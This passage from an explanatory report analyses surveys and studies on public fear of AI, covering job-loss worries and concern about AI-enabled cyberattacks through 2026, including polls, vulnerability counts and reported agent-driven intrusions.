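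Other researchers disagree about how far the damage extends. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially for the young, because people take longer to find work. Dallas Fed research described in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026) suggests that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with other groups.

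These findings can be compatible. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a hotel job is employed, but she would not appear in the payroll count for an occupation exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that growth in less exposed jobs offset most, but not all, of the loss among young workers.

### Jobs at the end of 2026

By late 2026, layoffs had still not reached the level that workers, on average, feared. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. Unemployment can stay low even when hiring is weak because the supply of workers has shrunk.

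*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 job cuts from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies named AI in announcing. By another count, the monthly number peaked at 38,579 in May 2026 and was down to 1,265 in October. Gallup last polled workers about their fear of obsolescence in August. If news of layoffs drives that fear, the next poll should show less of it.

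The 208,000 figure counts only job cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. It leaves out cuts for which employers gave another reason, and jobs that went unfilled after someone left. But companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which would make the count too high. In June, Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

The missing hires may be more numerous. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The researchers say that employers never hired most of these workers, and that AI may be only partly responsible. Interest rates rose during the period, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic.

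California compares unemployment claims with how exposed each occupation is to AI. California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* reports no evidence of large-scale AI layoffs in the state. TechInformed quotes Ben Hyman, one of the researchers, as saying there were signs of an effect in the San Francisco Bay Area, in some technology-heavy industries and among highly exposed graduates. The claims data omit anyone who finds another job quickly or never applies for benefits.

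Danish data are better suited to testing what happens to people who use AI, because researchers can link workers' survey answers to official records of pay and hours. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that did this and found that the average effects on earnings and hours have so far been very close to zero, even where workplaces had reorganised tasks.

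### An error or a forecast

Taken literally, the average American answer implies that 20% of workers will lose their jobs to generative AI within two years. That would be 33 million people, since Carbonaro's unemployment figures imply that about 166 million Americans have jobs. Employers have blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts in three and a half years. Even if the true number were 50 times as large, it would be only about 10 million.

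So fear looks much too high for what has happened so far. American workers don't seem to exaggerate their risk in general, since they put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13%, slightly below the actual rate of 16%. A new risk is harder to judge because workers have no past layoffs of the same kind to go by.

Workers' answers may still be sensible as probabilities, even if there have been few layoffs. Suppose every worker thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will soon replace them all, and that otherwise it will replace nobody. The average answer would be 20%, but even if that forecast were right, there would be a four-in-five chance that nobody had lost their job two years later. Few layoffs would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecast. They would be much stronger evidence if workers faced separate risks, because about a fifth of them should then lose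 their jobs.

Workers may also be right about which occupations are in danger, even if they are wrong about how much. People in exposed occupations give higher estimates, and the clearest signs of weaker hiring are in those occupations too. But the decline is mostly among young workers, so an experienced accountant who is afraid because of her occupation may not be among those at risk.

The timing could also be wrong. Lichtenberg reports that only a quarter of American workplaces used AI by late 2026, so many employers have barely begun to find out how many staff they need. Goldman's economists expect hiring and firing to stay low through 2027 and AI to displace more workers in later years (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). Hartley and colleagues say their data can't show whether workers are correctly predicting losses that haven't arrived or misreading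 their own experience with AI.

### Why the British experiment found no change

In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT did not change people's average fear for their own jobs. Participants used it for less than half an hour, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with the American surveys. A claims handler who uses AI for a year also has time to see whether her department still replaces people who leave.

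AI had also improved greatly by the later surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that its score on a software engineering test rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. A programmer who found in July 2023 that ChatGPT couldn't do his job might have reached a different conclusion by March 2026, so both groups may have learned something true about the tools they had.

The British study is stronger evidence about cause and effect because it assigned people at random. The American workers' fear may have come before their use of AI, or something else may have caused both. But the British study tested only brief use, and regular use may have a different effect.

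Even if regular use does cause fear, the effect may be too small for an experiment the size of the British one to detect. In the American data, ten hours of use a week goes with 3.2 points more fear. The British researchers could have missed a change of up to about 3.6 points in the share of people who thought they were likely to lose their job. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests that an experiment would need many more people and much more time to detect an effect like the one in the surveys.

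## Fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks, from ChatGPT to the models of 2026

Most Americans were worried about cyberattacks before ChatGPT existed, so polls that find worry about AI-enabled attacks don't measure fear of AI alone. In September 2021, more than a year before the chatbot's release, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 1,071 adults. AP-NORC's *Most Americans are very concerned about cyber-attacks on U.S institutions* (2021) reports that 91% were at least somewhat concerned about attacks on financial institutions, including 68% who were very concerned. Suderman (2021), covering the poll for the Associated Press, wrote that about nine in ten were also concerned about hacking that involved their personal information, government agencies or certain utilities.

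If 91% of people are already concerned, a new technology can raise that figure by at most nine points. SC Magazine quotes Michael Daniel, a former senior cybersecurity official in the Obama administration, as saying of the 2021 results that "we don't need to do a whole lot more awareness raising".

In the 2021 poll, more than 75% of people aged 60 and over were very concerned about attacks on national security, government services and health care, compared with less than half of those aged 18 to 29. Older Americans also tend to say they know less about AI. If a later survey found that people who know AI well are less worried about AI-enabled attacks, the difference might be due entirely to age, because younger people were already less worried about cyberattacks before ChatGPT was released.

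### Security on Twitter before and after ChatGPT

Tweets about security have a similar baseline problem. Koonchanok et al. and Okey et al. both found that most tweets about ChatGPT and cybersecurity expressed worry, but people rarely tweet positively about hacking in the first place.

*Perspectives of Non-Expert Users on Cyber Security and Privacy* (2022), published about five months before ChatGPT's release, tracked non-experts' tweets over three years, including the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The study trained one program to recognise tweets about cyber security and privacy and another to recognise accounts belonging to non-experts. The tone was generally negative, and the share of fairly neutral tweets fell every year, so opinion seemed to be getting more polarised before chatbots became a topic of discussion.

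A negative tone in the ChatGPT tweets could therefore come from the subject of security rather than from the chatbot. Researchers could test this by comparing each user's tweets about ChatGPT and security with their other tweets about security, much as Miyazaki and colleagues did for occupations.

Al-kfairy, Al-Adaileh and Sendaba (2025), in *ChatGPT Through the Users’ Eyes*, looked at about 11,000 tweets on ChatGPT's privacy and security, posted between November 2022 and January 2024. Users liked the chatbot's efficiency, but many were concerned about data privacy and misuse of AI. The negative tweets were mostly about privacy risks and ethics. A user who worries about what OpenAI does with her questions fears the company and may not have thought about hackers. The overall result also combines 14 months of tweets, so it can't show whether these worries faded.

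### Hackers, leaked data, fraud and AI agents

Since then, pollsters have asked Americans about several dangers. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025 for *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) covers a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* gives results from February 2026, and Quinnipiac University published a poll on AI on 30 September 2026.

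| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 | How concerned people were about "Cyberattacks with AI" | 85% concerned, 9% not at all concerned, 6% unfamiliar with the topic |
| Gallup poll in Semafor, October 2025 | How likely foreign governments are to use AI to attack the US in the next 20 years | Nearly nine in ten at least somewhat likely, including 43% very likely |
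| Pew, February 2026 | What the increased use of AI will do to people's personal information | 71% less secure, 10% not much difference, 3% more secure, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Which is more concerning: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so | 52% humans, 33% agents, 2% no harm, 12% no opinion |

Verasight's question is the only one in the table that mentions cyberattacks, and its answer options probably raised the total share of people who said they were concerned. The options were extremely concerned (32%), very concerned (26%), somewhat concerned (27%) and not at all concerned. People who were slightly uneasy or hadn't thought about it much had no option of their own, and many of them must have chosen "somewhat". The 58% who were very or extremely concerned are a better guide to how many people were seriously worried.

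Excluding people who were unfamiliar with the topic, 91% of Verasight's respondents were concerned (85.2 ÷ 93.8), the same as AP-NORC's 2021 figure for attacks on banks. But Verasight's 58% is lower than AP-NORC's 68%, which seems to include people who were extremely concerned as well as very concerned. Neither comparison shows how fear changed over those four years, because AP-NORC asked about attacks on a named target without mentioning AI, while Verasight asked about AI-enabled attacks in general.

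The Gallup question is even broader, because an attack with AI could mean a drone strike or a disinformation campaign as well as a computer break-in. It also measures how likely people think an attack is, rather than how much they worry about one.

Pew's question is about personal information, so people could answer "less secure" because they expect hackers to steal their records, companies to enter them into a chatbot, or a relative to do the same. The answers are unusually lopsided, with more than 20 people expecting less security for each one expecting more. Most Americans already held this view when Pew finished interviewing on 23 February, weeks before Anthropic announced the model that started much of the year's alarm about AI and hacking.

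Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers, so its figures show which one worried more people, but not how worried they were about either. "Harm to humanity" is also much more serious than a stolen password. Still, Quinnipiac conducted the poll after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents and related disclosures by OpenAI about its own systems, and more people were worried about what humans would do with AI.

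Anthropic found the same order in its survey of 51,993 Americans, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms worried them. Job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by becoming dependent on AI for thinking (56%) and being swamped by misleading information (52%). Criminal use and mass surveillance came next. Many fewer people worried about AI acting on its own.

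Criminal use ranked below misinformation, so at most about half of the respondents marked it. That is far below Verasight's 85%, even though criminal use is a broader category than cyberattacks. The question format probably explains much of the difference. People usually report some concern when asked about one named danger, but when given a list of 20 they tend to mark the ones that bother them most.

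### Fraud is the part people meet every day

Americans have much more direct experience of fraud than of the other dangers. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* describes a February 2026 poll in which only 28% said they had reported a scam to local or state authorities, and 15% to federal law enforcement. Official records therefore miss most scams.

Consumer Reports surveyed 4,682 adults in March and April 2026 for its *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026). Nine in ten had encountered a scam or cyberattack attempt, and about three in ten had had an online account taken over. But only 17% had ever lost money, including 7% who got it back, and the median loss was $235. Someone who regularly deletes fake delivery messages may reasonably conclude that scams are common and that she is good at spotting them.

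People learn little about AI from that experience. When Consumer Reports asked people where their most recent scam or attack had started, 21% couldn't say whether it was an email, a text, a phone call or something else. Telling whether the criminal used a chatbot to write the message is even harder, because a well-written fake bank email could have been written by an AI model or by a criminal with good English.

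Gottfried, Park and Anderson (2025), in *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, report a lower figure from Pew, which found that 73% of adults had ever experienced an online scam or attack. Consumer Reports' figure of 91% a year later counted unwanted messages from strangers and suspicious links, which nearly everybody has received, so the difference does not show that the share rose.

### Which questions pollsters have repeated

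The Verasight and Pew figures each come from a single poll, as does Quinnipiac's question about choosing between humans and agents, so none of them can show whether fear of AI-enabled attacks is fading. In date order, the figures fall from 85% to 71% to 52%, but only because the polls asked different questions.

Pollsters have repeated two questions on related subjects. Consumer Reports regularly asks Americans about their digital privacy, and Aspen Digital's *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), published with Consumer Reports, says consumers have become less confident that their data is private. This is some evidence that fear doesn't fade with familiarity, because people have had years to get used to both data breaches and chatbots. But confidence in privacy also depends on what companies and governments do with data, and people can lose it without thinking about AI. Consumer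 Reports finished its last survey on 18 May 2026, so the decline can't be a reaction to the warnings of that summer.

The other is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share who said "more harm" rose to 55% in March 2026 and was 53% in September, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. The question doesn't mention security, but several of the most alarming announcements about AI and hacking came between those two polls.

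### What became known in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its internal model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws in software without human help. It also started Project Glasswing, in which organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in critical software before criminals have a similar tool. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the project costs more than $100 million.

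The early results appeared in public lists of flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the record for any month before the announcement. Each entry is a flaw that somebody found and reported, so the rise, though understandably frightening, shows that defenders were searching much harder, with better tools. It doesn't show that criminals were breaking into more computers, and the software should be safer once the organisations have fixed the flaws.

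Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. This is a fair point about the first weeks after a release, but it is weaker as a prediction because attackers need time to learn a new tool.

In June, Anthropic released two models from the same family, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected cyber defenders and providers of critical infrastructure software. CX Today's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Class Claude Fable 5* quotes the company's warning that without safeguards, Fable 5's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". When a user asked Fable 5 about certain sensitive subjects, an older model answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions,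 sometimes with harmless requests.

SecurityBrief UK's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sparks cybersecurity warnings* (2026) collected reactions from security experts within days of the release. They were concerned that both attackers and defenders would find flaws faster. Later that month, Anthropic suspended access to both models over security concerns, according to World Economic Forum's *AI speeds cybercrime by exposing flaws, and other cybersecurity news* (2026). Anyone who followed this would have seen a company release a product, warn about it and withdraw it within weeks, which probably did not reassure them.

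In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away, and called for a response from the whole of society (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). But such a short timeline may not make people much more afraid, if they react as participants did to the job forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

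On 27 August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories warned in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, and that organisations from hospitals to technology firms could soon be at risk (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). The signatories know better than almost anyone what their models can do, but they also sell those models, including to companies that want to defend themselves.

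How people take such a letter depends on what they think of its signers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of them may have dismissed the letter as advertising. Others may have found it more alarming than a warning from a critic, because a company usually has little to gain from telling the public its product is dangerous.

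None of the pollsters above asked about AI-enabled cyberattacks both before and after any of these events. The closest question is Quinnipiac's about harm in daily life. Answers to it were steady between March and September, although Mythos Preview, Fable 5, the Five Eyes warning and the industry letter all came in between. Perhaps most people didn't hear about these events, or the news only confirmed what they already thought, since 71% had told Pew in February that AI would make their information less secure. The question may also be too broad to pick up a change in one fear. Someone who already expected "more harm" because of her job would have given the same answer both times, even if she became more afraid of hackers in June.

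The critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, became public in October, after Quinnipiac's poll, so the poll couldn't measure how people reacted to them.

### Did more people get attacked?

Epoch AI and Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, and again in September. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. If fear of AI-enabled attacks followed people's own experience, it should therefore have stayed about level over the summer.

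The word "detectable" matters here, because polls can easily miss a small rise. The smallest change that two polls can detect depends on how many people they question and how common the incident is. For two polls of n people each, in which a share p report an incident, the difference has to be larger than about:

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose each poll had 2,000 respondents, roughly as many as the poll in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), and 10% reported an incident in June. The threshold would be 1.9 percentage points, or slightly more after accounting for sample weighting. If 30% reported an incident, the threshold would be 2.8 points. A rise from 10% to 15% would therefore be obvious, but a rise to 11% would be indistinguishable from chance, even though it would represent more than 2.5 million additional Americans.

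The polls are good evidence against a sudden wave of successful attacks on ordinary people, but weaker evidence about attacks on hospitals, banks and factories. People may also be slow to learn that an attack has affected them. The World Economic Forum reports that in May criminals leaked 9.4 gigabytes of records from systems that 7-Eleven used for franchisees' documents. A franchisee whose documents were among them might not find out for months, and would have no way of telling whether the thieves had used AI.

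A much more alarming number circulated in November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats a post on X, according to which "Rand Group" estimated that the yearly rate of cyber incidents rose from 3,500 to almost 10,000 after the launches of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. An investment site repeating a social media post is a poor source for such a figure, and the post includes no definition of an incident. Better detection or more reporting could also raise the count.

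Even so, the estimate could be right without contradicting Edelman. If all of the extra 6,500 incidents a year happened in the United States, each would have to affect about 800 adults who noticed it to raise the national share by two points. A break-in at a big retailer can affect far more people than that, but one at a parts supplier might affect nobody outside the firm.

Evidence from actual break-ins is less dramatic than the warnings. The law firm Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites Verizon's annual study of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, in which 31% began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability and 13% with stolen login details. Exploiting vulnerabilities, the kind of attack Mythos Preview made people worry about, had overtaken stolen logins as the most common way in, but the figures don't show that AI caused the change. Clyde & Co think AI's most immediate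 effect may often be to make existing kinds of attack faster, larger and better in quality.

By late November there were reports of attacks by AI agents. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes an account by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of incidents in which agents tried to break into one organisation's systems after another. Some services went down, and in some cases the attackers got a foothold inside. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools were common, but attackers could now work faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

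This supports the warnings but also corrects them. Someone who had imagined a machine with secret powers might be relieved to learn that old weaknesses were to blame, because organisations know how to fix those. But a hospital manager who knows how many old weaknesses her own systems have might worry more. The account came out two months after Epoch AI's September poll, so the lack of a rise over the summer doesn't rule out one in the autumn.

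### Why using AI may not calm this fear

A person could use AI every day for three years without learning anything about its hacking abilities. A bookkeeper can test whether ChatGPT can do a month-end report, but not whether an AI model could break into her bank. She doesn't have the skill to judge the attempt, it would be illegal, and AI companies try to prevent it. If she had asked Fable 5 about certain security subjects, a weaker model would have answered, and she would have learned only that the safeguard worked.

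She therefore depends on experts and the news, and experts grew more alarmed as they learned more. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In some areas it tested, performance was doubling every eight months. These gains would have given testers who found the early models weak good reason to change their minds.

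Discovering a tool's limits can't calm people for long if the limits are temporary, as AI's limits in hacking often were. The public's early worry may have been about right, or right only by accident, since nine in ten people were worried about cyberattacks when no AI model could do much to help with one.

Experts' incentives can affect what they tell the public, though. Benny Czarny, one of those who warned about Fable 5 in June, runs the security company OPSWAT, and security companies do better when their customers are worried. AI companies have reasons to make their models sound powerful, and intelligence agencies are criticised more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. News outlets have more to write about when an attack happens than when it doesn't. Sceptics may therefore get less attention than their arguments deserve.

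Results could eventually calm people where use can't, but quiet months are weak evidence at first. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will cause a big wave of attacks on ordinary people, and a 40% chance that such a wave, if it is coming, would show up in polls by September. After a poll that finds no rise, the chance should fall to:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

That is a noticeable drop, but it leaves plenty to worry about. A second quiet period would bring a further drop unless, for example, a security agency reported attacks by AI agents in the meantime.

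Good defence makes it harder to judge whether fears of cyberattacks were justified. If organisations fix most of the flaws that Mythos Preview and similar models uncover, attackers may get in less often than experts feared in June. To most people, this would look the same as if the experts had been wrong. Fears of job loss are also harder to judge when governments or employers act on a warning, but workers can at least see whether their colleagues still have jobs.
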